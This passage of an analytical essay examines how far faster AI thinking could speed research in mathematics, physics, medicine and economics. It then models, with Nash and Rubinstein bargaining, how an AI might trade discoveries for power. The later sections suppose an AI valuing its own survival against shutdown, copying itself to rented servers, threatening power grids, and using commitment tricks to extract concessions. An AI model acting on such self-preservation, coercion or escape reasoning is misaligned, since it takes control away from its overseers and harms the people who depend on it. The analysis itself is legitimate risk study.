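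*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, a skill that researchers call taste. It estimates that the progress an AI can get from a given amount of computing power for experiments doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of ability. One well-known forecasting model had used a figure of about 8 points. With the new figure, better taste alone keeps progress accelerating in 88 per cent of the model's simulations, up from 51 per cent.

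If that is right, computing power is a weaker limit than most of the five researchers thought, but getting around it requires a more capable AI. It is less clear whether the same AI could do so by thinking for longer. One commenter on the SlowCorp essay suspects that thinking longer about an experiment has steeply diminishing returns, and adds that researchers acquire taste mostly by seeing how experiments turn out. An AI that thinks faster would still have to wait as long for those results as anyone else with the same chips.

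### A ceiling on useful researchers

Philip Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that there is a limit to how much extra copies can speed up research. Formulas like N^k have no such limit, however small k is. His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

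Trammell proposes that useful research effort is either the effort available or the most that current "parallelization technology" can put to use, whichever is smaller. The term covers anything that helps divide up research and combine the results, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents or a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once. AIs may be much easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know, and Trammell expects this to raise the limit a great deal. But that would be a single large increase, and a population of AIs that kept growing could still reach the new limit.

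What happens then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the research effort, AI progress can accelerate without limit, as the usual models predict. If it rises more slowly than the research effort but faster than technology in general, progress also accelerates without limit but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may bring a higher growth rate that doesn't keep increasing. Trammell doesn't say which is most likely, because hardly anyone has studied the question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, to find out when extra agents stop being useful.

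If there is a limit to what adding more minds can achieve, speed becomes more valuable, because one fast mind doesn't have to coordinate with others. But speed doesn't solve every problem Trammell describes. He thinks a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other. Copies of today's models tend to share the same biases, and a single fast copy would have them too, with no colleagues to disagree with it.

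Trammell's other limit, that some steps in an experiment must follow others, applies to fast minds as much as to large groups. Suppose a company needs four training runs of three months each, and its researchers spend a week after every run deciding what to do next. The programme takes about 56 weeks, and an AI that made each decision in under a second would shorten it only to about 52.

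## How far thinking can go without experiments

Some research doesn't involve waiting for training runs or laboratories. A mathematician can work with nothing but a computer, while a medical researcher has to give people a drug and see what happens. A fast mind should therefore do much better in fields like mathematics than in fields like medicine.

| Field | What thinking can settle | What someone has to measure | How long the measuring takes |
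|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether a statement follows from the axioms | Nothing | No time, though checking a proof can take days or weeks |
| Physics | What a theory predicts, and where rival theories differ | Which prediction comes true | Months with existing equipment, decades with a new collider |
| Medicine | Which treatments are worth trying | Whether they are safe and work in people | Usually six or seven years of trials |
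| Economics | What past data show | How people respond to a new policy | Years, and some events come once in a generation |

### Proofs

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, whose inputs are points on a plane. Riemann conjectured that, apart from an easily explained set, all the points where the function equals zero lie on one straight line. If they do, a known formula for counting prime numbers is never wrong by much more than the square root of the number you count up to. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000.

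In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result that the proof builds on, to 16 November, 41 days later. In July, forecasters still expected a proof in the 2040s.

The AI had human help, however. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, the proof seems to have required Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent results. Some months earlier, Anthropic had asked Claude to prove the hypothesis and got a lesser result about the zeros instead.

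Besides speed, running many copies of Claude at once probably also helped make the 41 days possible. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. If a line takes about 20 tokens, one copy of a model writing 50 tokens a second would need 11 weeks just to type it out. Alpöge and Claude finished in less than six, so if Claude didn't run as many copies, it must have run faster than usual.

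Checking the proof took about a day. The maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independent checking programs accept it (Lean and Mathlib communities 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). They could work this quickly because experts had already vetted the formal statement in the library, and one of the checking programs came with a proof of its own reliability. Breitner (2026), *Riemann con leche*, describes creating that program shortly before, after AI models became good at finding bugs in Lean.

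Even a day of checking limits how much an AI can gain by thinking faster. If Alpöge and Claude had found the proof instantly, checking it would still have taken a day, so the whole process would have taken one day instead of 42. Extra thinking speed therefore could not have made the process more than 42 times faster. An AI that trusted its own work could skip the check, but others would then have little reason to believe the result.

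The second big result took longer to check. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists have used it for decades without a proof that its equations define a consistent quantum theory in four-dimensional spacetime. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its AI had proved this for the pure theory, which leaves out matter. That is half of a million-dollar prize problem. The other half, showing that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

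A committee of five physicists and mathematicians spent a month on the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but that it is hard to tell whether it proves the theorem announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills, so the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues hoped to release the proof the following week, but they finished on 25 November. Most of the delay came from people working out what the right statement was, and a faster AI would have shortened that work only if they had been willing to trust its answer.

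On the same day in October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a type of puzzle with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. The task is to find out whether any combination of choices meets all the conditions. Computer scientists had assumed that the hardest puzzles take at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's AI found a method that needs fewer steps than this for every such c, once the puzzles are large enough. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of the company's internal models had found the core of such a method on 16 October with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted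 simpler proofs within days.

The three results differ in what anyone can do with them. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and hundreds of papers and books already explored what would follow if it was (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Physicists had likewise assumed that Yang–Mills theory made sense. People could have used either fact without the proof. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, made a similar point in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. He argued that settling whether their solutions always stay smooth would not radically change weather modeling, because engineers already know from experience where the equations work (Tao, 2026).

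The Exponential Time Hypothesis was different because most experts had believed the opposite of what turned out to be true. The discovery also shows that a better method can help more than speed. A millionfold speed-up barely helps a computer that has to try every combination, whereas a better method reduces how fast the work grows as the puzzle gets larger, though this one may help only with enormous puzzles. Speed could help an AI find such methods sooner, and theoretical computer science doesn't require laboratory experiments that would slow the search.

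People will take much longer to understand these proofs than computers took to check them. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three new results by how "digested" they are and puts the Riemann proof last. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. But AI can speed up the reading too. Torres also describes a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of it going online, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

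### Rival theories and the same data

Theoretical physicists spend much of their time on calculations, and AI has become very good at these. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 problems with unpublished answers, each about a day's work for a leading expert. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get almost 90 per cent right. When Raju's team showed it the official answers to the rest, it found subtle mistakes in them, which brought its score to 49 out of 50. Each correct answer cost less than $3 on average.

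Kagan-Kans also describes a physicist whose doctoral thesis took a year and 500 pages of hand calculations. Claude recreated the core of it in 10 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so Claude was roughly 200 times as fast. That is close to the speed-ups estimated by counting tokens, but the comparison overstates Claude's advantage, because the physicist also had to find out what was worth calculating.

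But a correct calculation shows only what a theory predicts. Two theories can predict the same results for every experiment that anyone has done, and then more thought cannot choose between them on the evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, makes this exact. For theories A and B,

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)],

where P(A | data) is the probability of A given the data. If both theories fit the data equally well, the first ratio on the right equals 1, and the odds stay where they were before anyone looked. A thinker can still prefer the simpler theory, and physicists often do.

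Reasoning from accepted laws can mislead, as astronomers learned from the work of Urbain Le Verrier in the nineteenth century. Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted, and Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot, on their first night of looking. Le Verrier then noticed that Mercury was straying too, and in 1859 he proposed another unseen planet. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it. In 1915 Einstein showed that Mercury strays because Newton's law of gravity is slightly wrong. Le Verrier had reasoned the same way both times, and only telescopes could show that the second planet didn't exist.

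The story also supports the other side, because the figures for Mercury were available for 56 years before anyone had the right idea. A fast thinker might have saved several decades. Yudkowsky's falling apple would not have been enough to favour Einstein's theory over Newton's, though. Over a drop of one metre, the two theories differ by about one part in ten million billion, which no webcam could detect. He claimed only that an ideal reasoner would have Einstein's theory among its hypotheses. Ranking it first would take better data, and many physicists were convinced only by photographs from the eclipse of 1919, which nobody could have made happen sooner.

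Today's open questions need more expensive equipment. Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle in 1964. In 1994, CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved the collider that would find it, and announced the discovery in 2012. Most physicists expect clear effects of quantum gravity, the attempt to combine quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, at energies about a million billion times higher than that collider can reach. According to 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese article on how long physics can hold out against AI, researchers have already used GPT-6 Astra to produce new proposals for quantum gravity, but neither an experiment nor a computer can test them. It adds that AI has not yet made a physics discovery that physicists recognise as major. A faster AI would produce more proposals without making it any clearer which was right.

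A fast thinker does better where physicists already trust the equations and only the calculations are hard, as with the rules that govern how atoms bond. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that learned to approximate these rules. It proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the company's science programme, equates this with 800 years of progress, but he also says that somebody still has to make and test the most promising materials. If making and testing each one took a laboratory a day, all 380,000 would take one laboratory about a thousand years, or a thousand laboratories about one year. The comparison with 800 years leaves out this work.

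### Eight years of trials

Medicine depends on the outside world more than physics does, because biologists have no short set of equations from which to calculate what a drug will do to a patient. In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), a widely used analysis of the drug industry, Steven Paul and colleagues give these typical times:

| Stage | Years | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a first molecule | 1 | Chemists look for something that acts on the chosen target, usually a protein |
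| Improving it | 3.5 | They make and test hundreds of variants |
| Preclinical tests | 1 | Researchers test for safety in cells and animals |
| Phase I | 1.5 | A few dozen people take the drug, mainly to test its safety |
| Phase II | 2.5 | Up to a few hundred patients take it, to see whether it works |
| Phase III | 2.5 | Hundreds or thousands take it, to confirm that it does |
| Approval | 1.5 | Regulators review the results |

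The last four stages take eight years. Suppose a company already understands the disease well and needs only two years of thinking before its trials begin, so the whole project takes ten. In Amdahl's law, p is then 0.2, and the total speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25. A mind 100 times faster than a human would do the thinking in a week, and one a million times faster would do it in about a minute, but the drug would take about eight years to arrive in both cases.

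Moderna's COVID vaccine is an extreme example of how little time faster design can save. The company settled on the design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. An infinitely fast designer would have saved two days. However, the design took so little time only because scientists had already studied related viruses for years.

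AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the usual example of AI speeding up biology. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kohli reports that AlphaFold's database now covers more than 200 million proteins, nearly all that scientists have catalogued, and that more than three million researchers have used it. For many proteins, the predicted shape is good enough to replace the experiment.

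AlphaFold could predict protein shapes only because biologists had spent decades measuring them in laboratories, and it learned from their results. Nobody could have got the same predictions in 1970 by thinking harder. Kohli also lists how proteins change shape and what they do as open questions. Both matter to drug designers, since a molecule that fits a protein won't treat a disease if the protein has little to do with it. Richard Harrison (2016) found that about half of the drugs that failed in Phase II and III between 2013 and 2015 failed because they didn't work well enough. Knowing a protein's shape shortens the first few years of drug development, but most of those failures came later.

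Drugs designed with AI show the same pattern. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 per cent of them had passed Phase I by the end of 2023, well above the industry's average. About 40 per cent had passed Phase II, close to the average, though only ten drugs had got that far. So AI seems to be good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, but there is less evidence that it is good at choosing what those molecules should act on.

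One of the best-known examples is rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for preclinical tests in about 18 months. People first took the drug in 2021, and the Phase II results came out in June 2025. Among 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 less. This is encouraging, but the trial was small, and the large trials still lay ahead. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug whose developers relied heavily on computer simulation, succeeded in Phase III in late 2025, two years after those trials began. At the end of 2025, no regulator had yet approved a drug that AI had designed from scratch.

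Could a fast mind shorten the eight years themselves? A better drug would help, as Amodei pointed out. A common rule of thumb for the size of a trial is that

patients needed in each group = 16 / d²,

where d is the size of the drug's effect compared with the normal variation between patients. If d is 0.2, the trial needs 400 patients in each of two groups, and if d is 0.4, it needs only 100. Suppose hospitals can recruit 40 patients a month and each patient takes the drug for a year. Doubling the effect then cuts the trial from 32 months to 17. No further improvement can bring it below the 12 months for which patients take the drug, unless researchers find an earlier sign that it works.

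Running more trials at once raises the chance of a success but doesn't make any trial shorter. On the figures of Paul and colleagues, only about one drug in nine that enters Phase I reaches patients. A company that tested 20 unrelated drugs side by side would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success, but the successful drug would still take eight years. The company would also need 20 times as many volunteers, and faster thinking doesn't supply them. Overlapping the phases can save time, as it did for the COVID vaccines. Moderna's final trial also finished quickly because infections were spreading fast among its 30,000 volunteers, so it soon became clear whether the vaccine protected people. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia would take longer, because it can't end until enough volunteers have developed dementia.

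The most ambitious hope is to replace trials with simulations of the human body. How much this could save depends on how well thinking can stand in for testing, which economists would measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0, extra thinking can't make up for any missing tests. At 1 or above, enough thinking can make up for almost any shortage. Between those values, if thinking starts as a share p of the work and then becomes unlimited,

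maximum speed-up = (1 − p)^(−e/(1 − e)),

where e is the elasticity. Amdahl's law is the case in which e is 0.5.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites an estimated elasticity of 0.7 between labour and machinery in American factories, and suggests that research may have similar bottlenecks. If the same elasticity held for drugs, unlimited thinking would cut the ten-year project to about six years. With an elasticity of 0.9, it would take about 16 months. Nobody has measured the elasticity for medicine, and it can change as simulations improve. But a regulator would accept a simulated trial only after comparing many earlier simulations with results from real patients, so simulation would save little time on the first drugs developed this way.

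Much of medical research also requires more than thinking. Epoch AI judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as preparing tissue samples and writing papers, and for only one of the five most important. Robots could take over much of the laboratory work, which would make an AI more useful whatever its thinking speed.

### Studying an economy from the inside

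Economists can't make the events they study happen faster. The United States has quarterly figures for its total output going back to 1947, about 320 in all. It has had about a dozen recessions since the Second World War. When a central bank raises interest rates, the full effect on prices usually takes a year and a half or more to appear, and by then other things have changed too.

Experiments could separate the causes, but a government can't give half of its economy a new currency and leave the other half alone. Causing a recession to see what happens would also be unfair, and probably illegal. Small experiments are possible, but some take many years. In 2018, researchers working with the charity GiveDirectly began to study what happens when everyone in a village has a guaranteed income. They promised people in some Kenyan villages monthly payments for 12 years, because people may behave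 differently if they know the money will last. Thinking faster won't reveal the effects of all 12 years of payments before about 2030.

Economists also face a difficulty that physicists don't, because the people they study react to what economists find. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and it is now known as the Lucas critique. His target was the practice of using patterns in past data to predict what a new policy would do. The best-known case concerns inflation and unemployment. Suppose that in some country

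unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in per cent. Employers hire more people when prices rise faster than expected, since their sales bring in more while wages lag behind. If people have long expected inflation of 2 per cent, the data will show that unemployment falls whenever inflation rises.

A government that sees this pattern might push inflation up to 6 per cent to bring unemployment down to 3 per cent. This works at first, but workers soon notice that prices are rising faster and ask for higher wages. Once everybody expects inflation of 6 per cent, unemployment returns to 5 per cent but inflation stays at 6. The pattern in the data was real, but it held only as long as nobody tried to exploit it. Many governments had believed for years in a stable trade-off, yet in 1975 American inflation was about 9 per cent and unemployment 8.5 per cent.

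The same thing happens on a smaller scale in financial markets. McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 patterns that researchers had found in share prices and calculated that the returns from trading on them were 58 per cent lower after publication. An AI could avoid some of this decline by keeping its findings secret. But its own trades would move prices, and other traders can learn from those movements without knowing who caused them.

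Lucas thought economists should model what people want and how they form their expectations, then work out how they would respond to a policy that nobody had tried. A fast mind could do much more of this than people can, and simulate millions of households reacting to each other. It would still need to know how quickly people change their expectations, and this might be different once they knew an AI was advising the government. To find out, it would have to try a policy and wait to see how people responded.

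Even so, there is a lot left to find in existing data. In 1963 Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz changed how economists understood the Great Depression, using figures that were mostly 30 years old. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania didn't, and David Card and Alan Krueger used the difference to study how the change affected jobs in fast-food restaurants. History must contain many more accidental experiments like this that nobody has studied. A fast thinker could also correct mistakes. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, found that an influential 2010 paper on government debt had left out five countries because of a spreadsheet error. An AI that checked every published paper would have found the error within days, and probably many others like it.

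A mind that can test millions of ideas on the same few events will find many patterns by chance. Suppose an AI invents a million rules for predicting whether a recession will be long or short, and tests them on 12 past recessions. If none of the rules has any real value, each has a one in two chance of being right about a given recession, and a one in 4,096 chance of being right about all 12. About 244 rules will still have a perfect record. The AI can throw out those that make no economic sense and test the rest on other countries, though many of their recessions happened at the same time and for the same reasons. After that it needs new recessions, each of which would eliminate about half of the remaining rules. Getting from 244 rules down to one would take about eight recessions, or roughly half a century at the usual rate.

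## When discoveries give an AI bargaining power

An AI that found a cure, or a reliable way to predict recessions, would still need people to give it something in return, such as money, computers or influence. The third step of the argument assumes that they would. Economists have studied such bargains since the 1950s, and in most of their models, what someone gets in return for a discovery depends as much on what each side would have if the talks failed as on how good the discovery is.

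### Splitting the value of a cure

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two rational parties would divide the gains from a deal. Each side's fallback is what it gets without a deal, and its gain is whatever it gets beyond that. Under Nash's rule, the parties choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains. If both sides want as much as they can get and don't mind risk, each gets its fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted from the total.

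Suppose a cure is worth 100 to people, and the AI that found it can share the recipe at no cost. If neither side has an alternative, they split the value equally, and people pay 50 for the cure. Now suppose people can get 80 from another source, perhaps an older treatment. Only 20 remains to share, so the AI gets 10 and people end up with 90. An equal split of the 20 makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. Here the product is 10 × 10, or 100, but if the AI got 15, it would be 15 × 5, or 75.

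The outcome depends on how people would get the 80. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) distinguishes what a side receives while the talks continue from what it could get by leaving them. Patients can keep taking an older treatment during the talks, so the calculation above applies to it. If the 80 would instead come from a rival supplier who will deal with people only if they break off the talks, people accept nothing below 80, and the AI keeps the other 20. A rival offering 40 would make no difference, because people expect 50 from the AI and would not leave for less.

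| Value of people's alternative | AI's share if people have it during the talks | AI's share if they must walk out to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 80 | 10 | 20 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 5 |

Being more afraid of ending up with nothing also reduces a side's share. If people valued their share by its square root, so that the first 25 mattered as much to them as the next 75, the AI would get two-thirds of the 100. Patients who will die without the cure are in roughly this position.

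Thinking speed is not part of Nash's rule, which assumes that the two sides bargain equally well. Speed can help an AI only indirectly, by letting it make more valuable discoveries or make them while people still have no good alternative. How long people lack an alternative depends on the AI's rivals. Some discoveries would give the AI very little leverage even if it had no rivals. For example, mathematicians have already worked out much of what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis is true, so they would lose little if an AI withheld a proof.

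### An AI that people can switch off

In these examples the AI loses nothing if the talks fail. But a real AI runs on electricity, cooling and chips that people supply, and somebody can usually turn it off. If failed talks lead to a shutdown, Nash's rule gives

AI's share = (value of the deal + people's loss from a shutdown − AI's loss from a shutdown) / 2.

Suppose the AI values its own continued running at 60, and people would lose 20 by shutting it down because it also does ordinary work for them. For a cure worth 100, its share is then 30 instead of 50. If it valued its running at 150 and people lost nothing by shutting it down, its share would be −25, so it would have to hand over the cure for free and add something worth 25.

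An AI with any long-term aim would lose a lot in a shutdown, and an AI that relies on speed would find it harder to escape one. A clever program could copy itself onto rented servers and be just as clever there, but a program that owed its speed to special hardware would run much more slowly. A speedup approaching a million-fold might take hundreds of square metres of custom silicon, so the AI would have nowhere else to run at that speed. If someone decided to cut the power a minute from now, an AI thinking a million times faster than a human would have almost two subjective years to write a plea, but someone would still have to read it before the minute was up.

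By the same formula, an AI could gain the stronger bargaining position if hospitals, banks and power grids came to rely on it. People's loss from a shutdown might then rise from 20 to 200. With the AI's own loss still at 60, its share would be 120, so people would give up the whole value of the cure and another 20 to keep the services running. However, that kind of reliance takes calendar years to develop and comes more from doing useful work cheaply and dependably than from thinking fast. People can also limit it, for instance by keeping a second supplier.

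### Who can afford to wait

Nash's rule doesn't describe how the two sides bargain. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a process that could lead to such a split. Two sides take turns proposing how to divide something. A side that refuses an offer makes the next one, with no limit on the number of rounds. The only pressure to agree is that both would rather have their share sooner. Rubinstein proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, only one outcome is possible if neither side relies on an empty threat, and that they reach it with the first offer.

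Whoever makes an offer has to give the other side as much as it could get by refusing, waiting and making a counter-offer. A side that loses little by waiting can therefore insist on more. If a week's delay reduces the value of the AI's share by 2 per cent and of people's share by 1 per cent, the AI gets about a third of the total.

A faster AI could also make its counter-offers sooner. According to *Walrasian bargaining*, the split in Rubinstein's model depends only on how impatient each side is and how often each makes offers, once the delays become very short. The following calculation applies the model to a fast AI and is new, not a published result. Let r1 be the AI's discount rate, the fraction of value it loses per day of delay, and t1 the number of days it takes to make a counter-offer after refusing. Let r2 and t2 be the same for people, and suppose that both sides can accept an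 offer at once. If the AI asks for a share x when it makes the offer and settles for y when people do, then

1 − x = e^(−r2 × t2) × (1 − y) and y = e^(−r1 × t1) × x.

Each equation makes one side indifferent between accepting an offer and waiting to make its own. For short delays x and y are almost equal, and

AI's share ≈ r2 × t2 / (r1 × t1 + r2 × t2).

| Case | AI's share of 100 |
|---|---|
| Both sides equally fast and equally patient | 50 |
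| AI replies a million times faster | 99.9999 |
| AI is a million times more impatient | 0.0001 |
| AI is a million times faster and a million times more impatient | 50 |

An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person would also be a million times more impatient if it discounted the future by subjective time. It is not unusual for a person to accept 3 per cent less to be paid a year earlier. At the same subjective rate, the AI would accept 3 per cent less to be paid 32 seconds earlier, and it would give up practically the whole payment to avoid a three-day wait. But an AI could instead discount by calendar time or not mind waiting at all, and it could slow itself down or pause until the reply arrived. The cancellation in the last row is therefore possible but not inevitable, because an AI's impatience depends on what it wants as well as on how fast it thinks.

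The result that the AI gets nearly everything is just as fragile. It assumes that people can accept an offer immediately and need time only to prepare a counter-offer. Suppose instead that they need a week to consider any offer, even one they accept, but can send a counter-offer along with a refusal. The AI then loses a week whenever it refuses, because people take that long to answer its counter-offer, while people who refuse hear back from the AI at once. This reverses the delays, so the same equations give the fast AI almost nothing. If people need a week to consider an offer and another week to draft a counter-offer, each side loses a week by refusing. Two equally patient sides would then split the value equally, whether the AI was a thousand or a million times faster than people.

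Speed matters even less if the two sides mainly fear that the talks will collapse. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares a model driven by impatience with one driven by the risk of a breakdown. Both lead to Nash's split when the pressure to agree becomes very small. If every refusal carries the same chance of ending the talks, an AI gains nothing by answering quickly.

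Both models also assume that each side knows how patient the other is and what the cure is worth, that nobody can seize the cure by force, and that everyone keeps to the deal. They allow for only two parties, whereas an AI might need the consent of its owner, a drug company and a government. The 1989 survey describes an example in which three parties must all agree and almost any division can result. Even with two parties, the model no longer gives a single answer if they can divide a dollar only into whole cents and a round of delay reduces the dollar's value to each of them by less than 1 per cent. Real people also turn down offers they find insulting. In laboratory experiments, many refuse less than about a fifth of the money even though refusing leaves them with nothing, so an AI that demanded 99.9999 per cent would probably get no deal.

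The rules of the negotiation can also remove the advantage of speed. *Walrasian bargaining* studies talks in which the two sides can trade any quantity of goods. In such talks, the outcome approaches the competitive price no matter how often each side makes an offer.

### Threats and commitments

People who refuse an AI's offer to sell a cure are no worse off than before. A threat to shut down the power grid unless they pay is different, because it lowers their fallback in Nash's rule. If the AI could reduce people's fallback from 0 to −100 without lowering its own, its share would rise from half of the 100 to all of it. The argument is usually about withholding discoveries, which is only a refusal to sell, but withholding becomes a threat when people already depend on whatever the AI would take away.

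A threat works only if people believe it. Rubinstein's model rules out threats that a party would not want to carry out when the time came. An AI that needs a country's electricity would not want to black out the country, so the model rules out that threat. The economist Thomas Schelling, writing in the 1950s, saw bargaining as a struggle to get around this problem by commitment, which means giving up one's own freedom to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its threat to stand and fight believable. If the AI could commit to accepting no less than 99 out of 100, and people knew it, their best reply would be to take the remaining 1.

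An AI may find it no easier than people do to commit itself to a final offer. It could encrypt the recipe for the cure and write a program that destroys the key at midnight unless the money arrives. But the people who run the computers could copy the files, restore a backup or set back the clock. The AI would also still know the recipe, so everyone would expect it to make a new offer after the deadline. Binmore and colleagues note that Schelling himself gave many examples of how hard it is to make a genuine take-it-or-leave-it commitment.

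Being slow is a good way for people to commit themselves. If a law forbids a government to pay extortioners, and parliament needs three months to repeal it, the government cannot give in to a threat with a midnight deadline even if it wants to. An AI that understands this has less reason to make the threat. Speed would help the AI commit first, but not before a law that was passed last year, and its commitment has no effect until the other side hears about it. If both sides commit to taking more than half of what they are bargaining over, they get nothing. A 1982 model by the economist Vincent Crawford shows that this can happen even when both sides are rational, and that a larger penalty for backing down doesn't necessarily make such deadlocks rarer.

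### Selling what the buyer has not seen

A discovery is also hard to sell, as the economist Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers can't tell what information is worth without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they have it and no longer need to pay. If the AI shows a drug company the structure of a molecule that cures a disease, the company's chemists can write it down, but if the AI refuses, the company has to pay without knowing whether the cure exists.

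Inventors usually rely on patents, which let them publish an idea and still charge for its use. But an American appeals court in 2022 and the British Supreme Court in 2023 ruled that an inventor must be human, so an AI that made a discovery alone could not patent it in either country. It could work through a person who contributed enough to count as the inventor, but that person would own the patent. Patents also depend on human courts, which may not be sympathetic to an AI that refuses to sell for anything less than control of the economy.

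The AI could also agree to be paid only if the cure works. This deals with the buyer's doubts but makes the AI wait for the trials. If the buyer pays in advance, the price is much lower. Suppose the company gives the molecule the usual chance of about one in nine of getting through the trials, which take eight years, and discounts later income by 5 per cent a year. A cure that would be worth 100 on approval is then worth about 7.5 today, even ignoring the cost of the trials, and an AI that received half of that would get less than 4. An AI with several successful drugs behind it could ask for much more, but building that record would take most of a decade.

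Some discoveries are much easier to sell. An AI that had found a faster way to solve a scheduling problem could solve a customer's own schedules and charge for each one without revealing its method. The customer can check each answer in seconds. Buyers also need little trust in the AI to accept a computer-checked proof. Most of these discoveries can be reached by thinking alone, so a fast mind would find it easiest to sell discoveries in the fields where its speed helps most. They are also the discoveries that a rival AI could most easily repeat.

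Once the AI has sold a recipe, it can no longer threaten to withhold it, and the buyer may pass it on. To keep its leverage, the AI would need a steady supply of new recipes. A fast thinker would be good at producing them, as long as it didn't have to wait eight years to show that each one worked.

### Profits from a few microseconds

A trader who acts on information before others do doesn't need to persuade anyone that it is true. The stock market is therefore the clearest real example of people making money from speed alone.

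Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two investments that follow the same index of 500 large American companies, a contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. Their prices move together almost perfectly over a minute but not over a few milliseconds. When one price jumps, a fast trader can make a nearly certain profit by buying or selling the other investment before its price catches up. The economists estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit on each hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between the two cities that cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

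All the fast traders see the same price at practically the same moment, so these profits don't require secret knowledge. They exist because exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Budish and his colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders and settle them together at a single price, for example every tenth of a second. A trader with a lead of 5 millionths of a second would then beat a rival only if the news came just in time for one of them, but not the other, to make the next auction, which would happen about one time in 20,000. Otherwise, they would have to compete by offering a better price.

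Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured how much is at stake in trading races across a whole market. Earlier researchers could see only the orders that succeeded, but Aquilina and his colleagues obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including the failed attempts. For each of the 100 largest companies, they found an average of 537 races a day, most often won by 5 to 10 microseconds. Trades in these races made up 22 per cent of all trading in those shares. The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth lost money when measured one second later.

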